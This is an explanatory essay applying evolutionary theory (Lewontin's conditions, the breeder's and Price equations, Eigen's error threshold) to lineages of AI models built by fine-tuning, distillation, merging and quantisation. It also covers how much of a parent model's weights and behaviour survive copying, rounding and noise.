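# Inheritance and copying fidelity among AI models, prompts and agent scaffolds

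## What must be true for AI models to inherit traits from one another?

Developers often make new AI systems out of old ones. They download a published model and train it further, train a small model on the answers of a large one, and copy prompts and program code from project to project, editing as they go. A series of models, prompts or programs, each made from an earlier one, forms a lineage. Biologists have identified the conditions a lineage must meet to evolve by natural selection, and these conditions don't require genes or even living things, so they also apply to AI models. Applying them means asking whether the differences among models reappear in their descendants, and how faithfully.

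### How developers make one model from another

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. The trained weights largely determine how the model behaves.

A base model is one trained from scratch, without building on an earlier model's weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which probably explains much of the appeal of starting from someone else's model.

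Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights. A developer might continue training a general model on radiological images, or reward it for the kind of answer that human testers prefer. An adapter serves a similar purpose, but the developer leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights that attach to them. The adapter therefore doesn't work without a base model.

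Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits to store, producing a smaller and slightly altered copy. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without full retraining, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. The *Hub documentation* from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, gives the example of a merge whose listed parents are InfinityRP and a Mistral 7B derivative called Layla.

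In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so the method works even when those weights are private. It can also require little data. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

The last two terms refer to things outside the model itself. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request, such as a company's preferred tone or a list of subjects to avoid. It is ordinary text, so anyone who has it can copy and edit it. An agent scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around a model that let it carry out tasks over many steps. It might include a memory, a web browser, or a program that feeds the result of each step back into the model.

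Composer 2, a coding model that many programmers use, shows several of these together. Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched it in March 2026 without mentioning its origin. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from Moonshot AI, and Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot's statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), described Kimi as the foundation and mentioned two further stages, continued pretraining and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to produce Composer 2. That figure doesn't measure how much of Composer 2's behaviour came from Kimi, which is what matters for inheritance.

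*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor made Composer 2.5 with the same recipe as Composer 2, training the weights of Kimi K2.5 further on code and then fine-tuning the model inside a simulated version of an agent scaffold. If so, Composer 2.5 inherited its recipe from Composer 2 but its weights from Kimi K2.5, which makes the two Composer models siblings by weights rather than parent and child, despite the version numbers.

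### Variation, fitness and heredity

When does descent of this kind add up to evolution by natural selection? The usual answer comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
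3. Heredity: offspring correlate with their parents.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. For AI models, "reproduce" can mean that people make derivatives of them, and a model's fitness is then roughly the rate at which its derivatives appear.

Two of Lewontin's remarks about fitness apply well to AI models. First, selection does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use but one divides faster, its share of the population still rises. Similarly, two base models could both gain derivatives every month while one's share of the total steadily shrinks. Second, fitness depends on surroundings. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group let strands of RNA copy themselves. The original strand and a mutant both doubled every 1.0 minutes under ordinary conditions, but with a chemical inhibitor present,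 the original took 4.1 minutes and the mutant 2.0. A quantised model seems to be in a similar position, with an advantage mainly where memory is limited.

Lewontin specified no mechanism for heredity. He noted that a population would evolve whether the correlation between parents and offspring arose through genes in the nucleus, other material in the cell, or culture. His 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable, but the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith showed that this is more than the argument needs. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction in that generation. Lewontin's later version requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

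So heredity is a statistical resemblance, and a comparative one. For Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, it is enough, given the other conditions, that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. No absolute standard of accurate copying comes into it. (Whether selection can then keep what it has built is a stricter matter, and involves the error threshold.)

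The resemblance between parent and offspring must also be at least partly independent of a shared environment, a condition Godfrey-Smith quotes from the biologist John Endler. This condition matters for AI because developers train on overlapping collections of web text and aim at the same public tests, so two models with no common ancestor may well share habits. A derivative's resemblance to its parent is therefore weak evidence of inheritance until someone compares the pair with unrelated models of the same period.

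The proviso also bears on a more generous reading of Lewontin. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, renames the third condition "retention" and calls it "straightforwardly satisfied" for AI. He counts any copying, learning or influence from earlier generations, and does not require literal reproduction. His examples are direct copying, modification of an earlier version, imitation, and the reuse of successful architectures and datasets in models trained from scratch. The first three easily fit the definition of heredity, but the last is doubtful. A dataset that everybody reuses makes all new models more alike without making any one of them resemble a particular predecessor more than the rest. Reuse counts as heredity only where different developers borrow from different predecessors and the differences persist.

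### How much of an advantage reaches the next generation?

Breeders have long had a formula for this. In its simplest form it reads:

R = b × S

S is the selected parents' advantage, the gap between their average and the whole population's. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. b is the slope of the parent-offspring regression. To find it for AI models, one would plot the average score of each parent's derivatives against the parent's own score, then fit a straight line. A slope of 0 means that a parent's score does not help predict its derivatives' scores. A slope of 1 means that each extra point in a parent goes with an extra point in its derivatives' average.

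If a population of models averages 50 points on a test and developers build only on a group that averages 60, S is 10. With a slope of 0.4, the response is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the derivatives average 54. They don't inherit the other 6 points because the group's high scores came partly from causes that do not pass on, such as luck with the test questions or a prompt that happened to suit one model.

Geneticists call this the breeder's equation and usually write the slope as h², the heritability. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on quantitative genetics, elements of the equation appear in Karl Pearson's work of 1903, and Jay Lush popularised it in 1937. If the line is straight, a parent that scores z has offspring that average μ + b(z − μ), where μ is the population mean. Among the selected parents, z − μ averages S, so their offspring exceed μ by b × S on average.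 The chapter states two assumptions. The line must be straight, because otherwise two groups of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages, and S alone no longer predicts the result. The population mean must also stay the same when there is no selection.

That second assumption looks fragile for AI, since developers fine-tune precisely in order to change a model. A more general formula, the Price equation, makes room for this:

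change in mean = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here w is a model's number of derivatives relative to the population average, z is its score, and Δz is its derivatives' average score minus its own. The first term, a covariance, measures the extent to which models with higher scores have more derivatives. The second is the average change in score from parent to derivative, with each parent weighted by its number of derivatives. In the example, the first term is 10 and the second is −6, because parents that score 60 have derivatives that score 54. The sum is 4, as before.

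Suppose fine-tuning also adds 3 points to every derivative, whatever its parent. The new average is 57, and an observer might credit selection with a gain of 7, though its contribution is still 4. A bias in transmission can also cancel the effect of selection. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the slope is 0.74 and individuals with more of a trait leave more offspring, yet the population does not change, because offspring tend to fall below their parents by just enough to cancel the gain. If each round of copying lowered every model's score in the example by 4 points, selection would likewise only keep the average from falling. *An exact form of the breeder's equation* (Heywood, 2005) separates the total change into five parts. One is the response to selection, and three others are forms of this bias in transmission.

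Another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, which seems especially relevant to models, has six parents, three short and three tall. Five have one child each, of their own height. The sixth, a tall one, has seven children, four tall and three short. Parents' and offspring's heights are strongly correlated across the six families, but average height stays the same because the parent with the most offspring passes on its height least reliably. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that fine-tuning lineages also vary widely in size. A parent-offspring slope that gives every parent equal weight could therefore mislead badly if a few heavily copied models behave differently from the rest.

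### Vertical and horizontal transmission

So far each derivative has had one obvious parent. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, use the standard term, vertical transmission, for traits that pass from parent to offspring. Strictly vertical inheritance produces a branching tree. In horizontal transmission, traits pass between members of the same generation, and in oblique transmission, they come from older individuals who are not the parents. AI models have no clear generations, so "horizontal" can cover any transfer between lineages. Bacteria often acquire genes this way, and companies acquire ideas this way from competitors.

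Inheritance through fine-tuning is vertical, from a parent model to its descendant. Inheritance through distillation is often horizontal, since the student commonly starts from the weights of its own base model and learns some of its behaviour from a teacher in another family. A regression of the student's traits on those of its base model alone will miss the teacher's contribution. Merging joins two branches that had separated. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as developers share improvements across lineages, which is part of a wider dispute over whether AI development is Darwinian or closer to breeding.

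It also matters whether a model inherits a description or a behaviour. Weights, prompts and code are descriptions stored in files, which a computer can copy exactly, including any traits that nobody has tested for. A student in distillation imitates behaviour instead. It receives examples of the teacher's outputs but not the teacher's weights, and training has to find weights that produce similar outputs. Both copying and imitation can satisfy Lewontin's third condition, but they probably go wrong in different ways, since files mostly change when someone edits them, whereas imitation can lose a trait that the examples did not happen to show.

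### The inheritance channels

An inheritance channel is a route by which traits pass from one artifact to a later one. Eight are in use or under study among AI systems:

- Copying and quantisation: the weights pass on whole, or with fewer bits.
- Fine-tuning and adapters: the weights pass on, and further training or added weights modify them.
- Distillation: a teacher's outputs become a student's training data.
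- Merging: the weights of several parents go into one model.
- Self-training: a model's own outputs, after filtering, become training data for its next version.
- Traces of deployment: text that models leave on the web or in stored conversations ends up in the training data of later models.
- Prompts and instruction files: people or models copy the text and edit it.
- Agent scaffolds: developers, or the agents themselves, copy and rewrite the code around a model.

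Public records cover only some of these. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's parent or parents, and the site labels the relation as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised version. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of these records, with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million parent-to-child links. The labels do not include distillation, so a student's page may list the model that supplied its weights but not its teacher.

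## How accurate must copying be before selection can build anything?

Lewontin's three conditions are enough to make a population change, but they don't guarantee that it keeps an improvement. Even when offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble strangers, copying errors can gradually remove whatever made the best parents better. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be to prevent this. He wanted to explain how the first self-copying molecules could have evolved, so his model deals with strings of chemical letters, such as RNA.

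### Eigen's limit

Suppose a sequence has L sites, and copying puts a wrong letter at any one site with probability u. If errors at different sites are independent, the whole sequence comes through intact with probability

Q = (1 − u)^L

With an error rate of 1% per site, a sequence of 10 sites is copied without error about 90% of the time, one of 100 sites about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 sites roughly 0.004% of the time.

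Now let one sequence, the master, reproduce σ times as fast as all the others. In the simplest case every mutant reproduces at the same rate, which we can set to 1, and no error ever turns a mutant back into the master. In the time that a mutant makes one copy, a master makes σ copies, of which σQ are masters. The master therefore persists only if

σ(1 − u)^L > 1

Otherwise the mutants outgrow it, even though each master reproduces faster than each mutant, because too many of the master's offspring are mutants themselves. Taking logarithms gives ln σ + L ln(1 − u) > 0. When u is small, ln(1 − u) is very nearly −u, so the condition becomes

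L < ln σ / u

This is the longest sequence that selection can maintain. The inequality can also be written as u < ln σ / L, where the right-hand side is the error threshold, the error rate above which selection can no longer keep the fittest type.

If σ is about 2.72, ln σ is 1, and an error rate of 1% allows about 100 sites. Cutting the error rate to a tenth of that allows ten times as many sites. A bigger reproductive advantage helps much less, because the limit grows only with its logarithm. At the same 1% error rate, 200 sites would need a master that reproduces about 7.5 times as fast as its mutants, and 1,000 sites would need one that reproduces more than 23,000 times as fast. A master that reproduces only 10% faster than its mutants supports just 9 sites.

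The master can also be rare well before it disappears. At equilibrium its own growth, σQ, must equal the population's average, σx + (1 − x), where x is the master's share. Solving for x gives

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

With ln σ = 1 and u = 1%, a master with 50 sites makes up about 38% of the population, and one with 99 sites makes up about 0.3%. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster later called such a population of related mutants a quasispecies.

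### Eigen's paradox

According to *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* (2010), the energy difference between correct and incorrect base pairs can reduce the copying error rate only to about 1%. The biologist John Maynard Smith therefore put the maximum length of an early RNA replicator at about 100 nucleotides (the letters of RNA), an estimate that *RNA World Modeling* (2022) repeats. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) points out that a gene of that length could encode a protein of just 33 amino acids.

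Longer sequences need more accurate copying, and more accurate copying needs enzymes, but only longer sequences can encode the enzymes. This is Eigen's paradox.

Modern cells copy DNA accurately enough to maintain long genomes. The enzymes that copy it, called polymerases, make about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 nucleotides, according to *Fidelity of DNA replication* (2018). Proofreading, in which the enzyme removes a wrong nucleotide it has just added, cuts errors by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A separate system then repairs mismatches in the finished strand. *The Rate and Spectrum of Spontaneous Mutations in Mycobacterium smegmatis* (2016) gives a typical bacterial error rate of about 10^−10 per base after all three steps, and notes that disabling proofreading in *E. coli* raises the mutation rate up to 200-fold. If ln σ is 1, an error rate of 10^−5 allows a genome of 100,000 sites, and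 a rate of 10^−10 allows 10 billion.

*Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* (2026) works through the same steps for a human cell, which copies about 12.8 billion nucleotides each time it divides. The polymerases alone would leave roughly 120,000 errors. Proofreading reduces these to about 1,280, and mismatch repair then leaves about one.

All of these enzymes need long genes, so none of this explains how early life got started. Many researchers think that RNA once both stored information and catalysed its own copying. A short RNA catalyst, or ribozyme, would need less accurate copying than a long one. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes the best candidate so far, a ribozyme of 45 nucleotides named QT45. It made its complementary strand with 94.1% accuracy per nucleotide, and 10.9%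 of the full-length products had no errors. If every error were harmful, Eigen's condition would require QT45 to reproduce more than nine times as fast as its mutants (1/0.109 ≈ 9.2), counting only this half of the copying cycle. The ribozyme carried out the other half, copying the complement back into QT45, in a separate reaction with building blocks that the team had picked for the purpose. Each half had a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days.

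Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, still counts the error rate among the unsolved problems of copying without enzymes, because the process leaves many unfinished strands that end in an error. The finished strands have fewer errors than average, since copying slows down after a mismatch.

The limit applies to keeping a long sequence, not to finding a useful short one. In experiments reported in *Emergence of ATP- and GTP-Binding Aptamers from Single RNA Sequences* (2023), simple functional RNAs appeared despite very inaccurate copying, and the inaccuracy may even have helped.

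### Losing the fittest type without dying out

A population that crosses the threshold does not necessarily die. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) shows why with a model of two types. The fitter type has 3 offspring and the other has 2. A fraction 2μ of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the less fit type, and a fraction μ of the less fit type's offspring mutate and die. The less fit type never mutates back into the fitter one.

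The outcome depends on each type's replacement rate, which is how many offspring of its own type it leaves. This rate is 3(1 − 2μ) for the fitter type and 2(1 − μ) for the other.

| μ | Replacement rate, fitter type | Replacement rate, less fit type | Fitter type's share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0% |
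| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |

(The shares assume that mutation comes before reproduction, so that a new mutant already reproduces at the lower rate.)

The two rates are equal when 3 − 6μ = 2 − 2μ, or μ = 0.25. This is the error threshold. Above it, the fitter type disappears, but the population keeps growing because the less fit type still leaves more than one surviving offspring. The population dies out only when μ exceeds 0.5, where 2(1 − μ) falls below 1. The loss of the fitter type is usually called "error catastrophe", which suggests something more sudden than what happens here, since the type's share falls steadily as μ rises to the threshold.

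The error threshold depends on how the two replacement rates compare, whereas extinction depends on their absolute size. If we multiply both fitnesses by 0.6, giving 1.8 and 1.2, the rates still cross at μ = 0.25, but both are only 0.9 at that point. The population would die out at μ ≈ 0.22, before the fitter type could lose to the other.

Some antiviral drugs work by raising a virus's mutation rate. Bull and colleagues argue that the virus's disappearance under these drugs is extinction, though researchers often described it as an error catastrophe. Most models of the error threshold can't represent extinction, because they hold the total population constant.

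### Neutral changes

So far every change to the master has been harmful. Real sequences tolerate many changes, and a change that leaves function and fitness as they were is neutral. Let λ be the fraction of mutations that are neutral. A site then escapes harmful change with probability 1 − u(1 − λ), and repeating the derivation gives a new limit on the error rate:

u < ln σ / (L(1 − λ))

If half of all mutations are neutral, the tolerable error rate doubles. The threshold then applies to preserving the function rather than the exact sequence. Neutral changes may accumulate until the original sequence disappears, while the population keeps performing the function that selection favours.

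The formula comes from Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*. They assumed that mutations don't influence one another, so two changes that are neutral separately are also neutral together. In their formula, neutrality raises the limit by a limited amount, whereas an earlier formula had implied that even a fairly low degree of neutrality could remove it altogether. Their formula agreed well with their simulations of RNA evolution.

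For two real ribozymes the increase is substantial. Szilágyi and colleagues report thresholds from earlier work of their group, with and without neutral changes:

| Ribozyme | Highest error rate that preserves the sequence | Highest error rate that preserves the structure |
|---|---|---|
| *Neurospora* VS | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| Hairpin | 0.042 | 0.144 |

By the formula above, these ratios correspond to neutral fractions of roughly 38% and 71%. Szilágyi and colleagues also tested the formula by calculating the exact equilibrium for every sequence of up to 16 letters in a two-letter alphabet. They found that the fraction of neutral single mutations predicted the threshold well once they corrected for mutations back to the favoured structure. They also applied the formula to 305 known ribozymes and other functional RNAs, and found that all of them could tolerate an error rate of 1%, which the best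 RNA-copying ribozymes of the time could achieve.

That would largely resolve Eigen's paradox for single genes, but I would not rely on it heavily, because the calculation treats any mutation that preserves a molecule's predicted folded shape as neutral.

Some mutations leave a ribozyme's shape intact but still ruin its catalytic site. When Gianni and colleagues tested all of the single mutants of the ribozyme QT45 and 98% of its double mutants in the laboratory, they likewise found that most of the mutations reduced its activity. A very short ribozyme may have few sites that can mutate without harm, so neutral mutations may help least when the sequence is already short enough to copy.

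*Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* (2011) casts even more doubt on neutrality's effect on the threshold. In its main model, the neutral fraction falls exponentially as mutations accumulate, so neutrality moves the threshold by only a few percent. The disagreement is largely about whether individually harmless mutations stay harmless in combination.

### Does the threshold always exist?

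Eigen's simplest case has one fit sequence and a vast number of equally unfit ones. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to each sequence, and this one has a single peak. In *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, Wilke (2005) objected that researchers had mistaken results from this special landscape for general predictions. Whether there is an error threshold, and at what error rate, depends on the landscape.

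He also claimed that no threshold can exist if some mutants are lethal. On Eigen's plain every mutant reproduces, so they can crowd out the master. Dead mutants don't compete, so a few masters should always survive in an infinite population of constant size. Wilke relied on a proof by Günter Wagner and Peter Krall, whose model arranges genotypes in a chain and lets each mutate only into its neighbour.

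*Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* (Takeuchi and Hogeweg, 2007) gives a counterexample. Its sequences have 50 sites, each error lowers the reproduction rate by 1%, and several errors can occur in one copying. Without lethal mutants, the fittest type declines smoothly as the error rate rises. When 95% of genotypes are lethal, a sharp threshold appears. This is because copying a mutant with one error can reverse that error and introduce another elsewhere, which leaves the offspring still one error away from the best sequence. This cannot happen in a model where genotypes form a chain and mutate only to their neighbours. The best sequence has no error to reverse, so it loses more of its offspring to mutation than its competitors do.

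In a reply printed with the paper, Wilke accepted the counterexample but maintained that the threshold depends on the landscape and is distinct from extinction. Both points seem right. Lethal mutants raise the error rate that the fittest type can tolerate, because they weaken its competition, but they don't always remove the threshold. Even without a sharp threshold, Takeuchi and Hogeweg found that the population drifted away from the best sequence at error rates far below those of random copying. So ln σ / u is best read as an estimate for one simple landscape, though the conflict between length and accuracy is much more general.

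### Survival of the flattest

When the error rate is high, a type that reproduces more slowly can displace a faster one if mutations harm it less. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because the winner occupies a lower, flatter peak in the fitness landscape than the type it displaces.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) gives an example with two competing populations, A and B. A's master sequence reproduces at rate 10 and B's at rate 8, but A's behaves as if it had 15 critical sites and B's as if it had 7. Below an error rate of about 2.8% per site, A wins. Between about 2.8% and 4.1%, B wins because its greater tolerance of errors outweighs its slower reproduction. Above about 4.1%, A wins again, but it then consists of mutants that reproduce at rate 6 and are no longer harmed by further mutation.

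Tejero and colleagues conclude that the error catastrophe is a case of survival of the flattest, in which the master sequence loses to its own mutants because they are more robust as a group. On this view, selection doesn't stop at the threshold, and the term "information crisis" is misleading. They are right that selection still operates, but the population adapts by losing its best sequence, and that loss is what matters for whether selection can accumulate improvements.

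According to Bull and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated an error threshold in an experiment by 2005. They suggested a test with ribozymes that join RNA strands. One class has about 70 critical bases, and two others have about 40. The class with 70 should outcompete the others only while its advantage outweighs the risk of error at its 30 extra critical bases. If all changes to critical bases are lethal and all others are neutral, the threshold is an error rate of roughly 0.003 per base for a 10% advantage and 0.01 for a 50% advantage.

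### Muller's ratchet

Even when the mutation rate is below the error threshold, a population can lose its best type by chance. In a finite population without recombination, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations may all happen to leave no unmutated offspring. If back mutations are too rare to restore that class, the loss is permanent and the next-best class becomes the best. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* (2013) calls each such loss a click of the ratchet and notes that researchers have observed the process in several experiments.

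The ratchet is a form of drift, so it disappears in an infinite population, but the error threshold remains because it follows from average rates of reproduction and mutation. In the earlier example, the master with 99 sites is just inside Eigen's limit and should hold a 0.3% share indefinitely. But in a population of 1,000, that share is about three individuals, which chance could easily eliminate. A small population therefore needs more accurate copying than Eigen's formula implies.

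### What the result assumes

The formula assumes that errors occur without regard to whether they help. It also leaves out improvements; Bull and colleagues note that quasispecies models treat mutation only as harmful, not as a way of finding better types. If a copying process tended to introduce useful changes, or to reject harmful ones before they spread, the raw rate of change would overstate the damage, and u would have to stand for only the harmful changes that get through.

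(1 − u)^L gives the correct fidelity only if errors are also independent. QT45 copies each nucleotide with 94.1% accuracy. If its errors were independent, about 6.5% of 45-nucleotide copies would be perfect, but Gianni and colleagues found 10.9%. The errors apparently cluster in some copies. For a given average error rate, such clustering leaves more copies perfect and so relaxes the limit.

Another assumption behind the threshold is that each copy comes from a single template. Higgs discusses a proposed form of early replication in which a strand grows on several overlapping fragments in turn. Short repeated stretches can then pair with the wrong fragment and scramble the sequence, even if no letter is miscopied. Recombination also breaks this assumption and can raise or lower the threshold.

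The theory also requires reproduction rates to stay fixed. Wilke notes that its conclusions don't carry over when a type's fitness depends on how common the other types are. The formula assumes, too, that each type multiplies exponentially when nothing limits it. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* (2024) finds that RNA-like molecules that grow more slowly than exponentially can tolerate more errors.

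Eigen's model assumes that there are no stored originals, and this may be its most important assumption. As Szilágyi and colleagues state the model, new sequences come only from copying the sequences now present. Once the last copy of the master sequence is gone, only a lucky mutation can restore it. Suppose instead that a permanent, undamaged master exists, and that one in ten members of each generation is a fresh copy of it. With 100 sites and a 1% error rate per site, 37% of those copies are intact, so the master's share never falls below about 3.7%, even if it has no reproductive advantage. An archive can therefore preserve a much longer sequence than Eigen's limit allows. But a later improvement remains subject to the limit until someone or something adds it to the archive.

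## What do copied, compressed and fine-tuned weights keep from their parent?

Most copies of AI models contain no errors, because people usually copy a model by downloading a file. The weights change when developers train them further or round them to save memory.

### Exact copies

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits. Networks and disks occasionally corrupt a bit, so download software often verifies the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's entire contents. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The publisher posts the checksum, and the recipient's computer recalculates it from the downloaded file. If the two differ, the recipient downloads the file again. The chance that a damaged file passes by accident is about 1 in 10^77.

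A checked download is even more accurate than a human cell's copying of its DNA, because any error can be fixed by downloading the original again.

Bits can also flip later, while the weights are in a computer's memory. *ReaLM* (2025) notes that error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair faults, handle these errors effectively. An unrepaired flip affects only the running copy and, like a mutation in a skin cell, is not passed on to descendants unless someone saves the damaged weights as a new file.

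The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit it hits. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight changes it by at most 0.1%, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent can turn 0.01 into 655. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three models on thirteen tasks and found that flips in particular exponent bits caused the worst damage in this format. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found flips in low-order bits almost harmless.

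*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that each randomly flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits of a small 8-bit model, probably some 200,000 bits per trial. The model's predictions collapsed in 26 of the trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. Some of the collapses were each caused by a single flipped bit. Most of these mutations therefore have almost no effect, but a few can make the model's predictions collapse.

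### Rounding the weights

Quantisation deliberately makes an inexact copy of a model's weights. In a simple version, the software divides the weights into blocks, finds the largest weight in each block, and spaces a fixed number of levels evenly across the range set by that weight. It then stores the number of the nearest level for each weight and one scaling factor for each block.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8 and another is 0.30. With 4 bits, the levels might run from −7 to 7, so they are 0.8/7 ≈ 0.114 apart. The weight 0.30 is closest to level 3, so it is read back as 0.343. With 8 bits, the levels run from −127 to 127 and are only 0.0063 apart, so 0.30 is read back as 0.302.

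These rounding errors differ from mutations in two ways. The same method always rounds the same weights identically, so everyone who quantises a model this way gets the same copy. Rounding that copy again by the same method changes nothing, so the errors don't build up over generations unless someone alters the weights in between.

Compressing a model's weights to 8 bits usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that most 8-bit copies scored within 2.5% of the original's accuracy, while losses at 4 bits varied with the method and the task. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that 8-bit and 4-bit copies usually lost 1–4%, but some losses were much larger: a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B lost 14% on a test of recognising toxic text, and an 8-bit copy of Phi-2 lost 17% on judging the sentiment of film reviews.

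Averages can hide such losses. In *Compress and Forget* (2026), 4-bit copies of three models lost only 1–2 points of accuracy overall, but 10–13 points when they had to retrieve one piece of information from among many with similar meanings. The loss didn't appear when the other items were arbitrary, which suggests that rounding damaged something fairly specific.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, made copies of four models at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. One of their measures was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On Wikipedia text, three of the models gave these results:

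| Copy | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10.23 | 8.12 | 6.98 |
| 4-bit | 10.50 | 8.35 | 7.06 |
| 3-bit | 11.44 | 8.98 | 7.22 |
| 2-bit | 16.95 | 12.56 | 8.40 |

(The 4-bit row is for the more elaborate of the two 4-bit methods that they tried.)

The table leaves out the original models because their figures look doubtful. Llama-3.2-3B reportedly went from 8.16 to 10.23 at 8 bits, the mildest compression, then barely worsened at 4 bits. Testing the originals with different software would explain that pattern better. Comparing the copies with each other is safer, and among them the sharp decline comes at 2 bits.

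Rababah and colleagues also checked whether a copy gets the same questions right as its parent, since two models can have equal scores but make different mistakes. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the original Mistral-7B answered 45.7% of questions correctly and its 4-bit copy 47.1%, but both were right on only 43.3%. The copy therefore missed 2.4% of the questions that the original had answered correctly and got another 3.8% right that the original had missed, so 6.2% changed even though the score rose by only 1.4 points. The 8-bit copy, which is compressed less, differed from the original on almost as many questions, 6.3%, so some of these changes may again come from the testing.

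They conclude that "no quantized model acts identically to its base parent". This is probably true, but two of their stronger figures exaggerate the difference. Their 31.8% "flip rate" includes questions that both models got wrong. They also found very low agreement on Winogrande, but that test has two options per question, and the models scored little better than 50%. Two models that are mostly guessing will disagree often, whether or not one is a copy of the other.

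### How much change can weights absorb?

Copying errors matter less when many changes are neutral. Pruning, which deletes weights or sets them to zero, is one way to estimate how much of a model is dispensable. In *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025), Llama2-7B-chat lost 0.7% of its average accuracy with 20% of its weights removed, 11% with half removed, and 43% with 70% removed. At 70%, its scores were close to random guessing.

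Larger models tolerate pruning better. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B fell from 72.1 points to 71.1 at 20% pruning and 66.5 at 50%. The smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 65.4 to 63.0 at 20% and 47.6 at 50%. These figures overstate the share of neutral changes because pruning methods remove the parts that seem to matter least. Random deletions would presumably do more harm.

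Adding random noise to a model's weights is closer to mutation. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random amounts to all of a model's weights at once. Its test scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance from the original weights, then collapsed. They call the region within that distance a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, with noise of standard deviation 0.01, they concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions did not lower its score on a safety test. Basins widen as models grow, and a model's basin can be narrower for one skill than for another. In Llama and Qwen models, the coding basin was relatively small.

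This resembles the flat fitness peaks that selection favors when mutation rates are high. The noise changes every weight at once, so the 90% is closer to the probability that a whole copy keeps its function. It is not the neutral fraction λ from the error-threshold formula, which counts changes at single sites.

The changes are also neutral only when answers are marked right or wrong. Chen and colleagues found that noise inside the basin often altered the wording of an answer but left its conclusion correct. When they instead measured the probabilities that the model gave to answers, performance declined smoothly and the basin disappeared.

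Some random changes to a model's weights improve its performance on a task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 random variants of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Larger models had a larger share of variants that beat the original on a given task, and on some tasks most variants did. However, the changes that most improved performance on one task generally hurt it on others.

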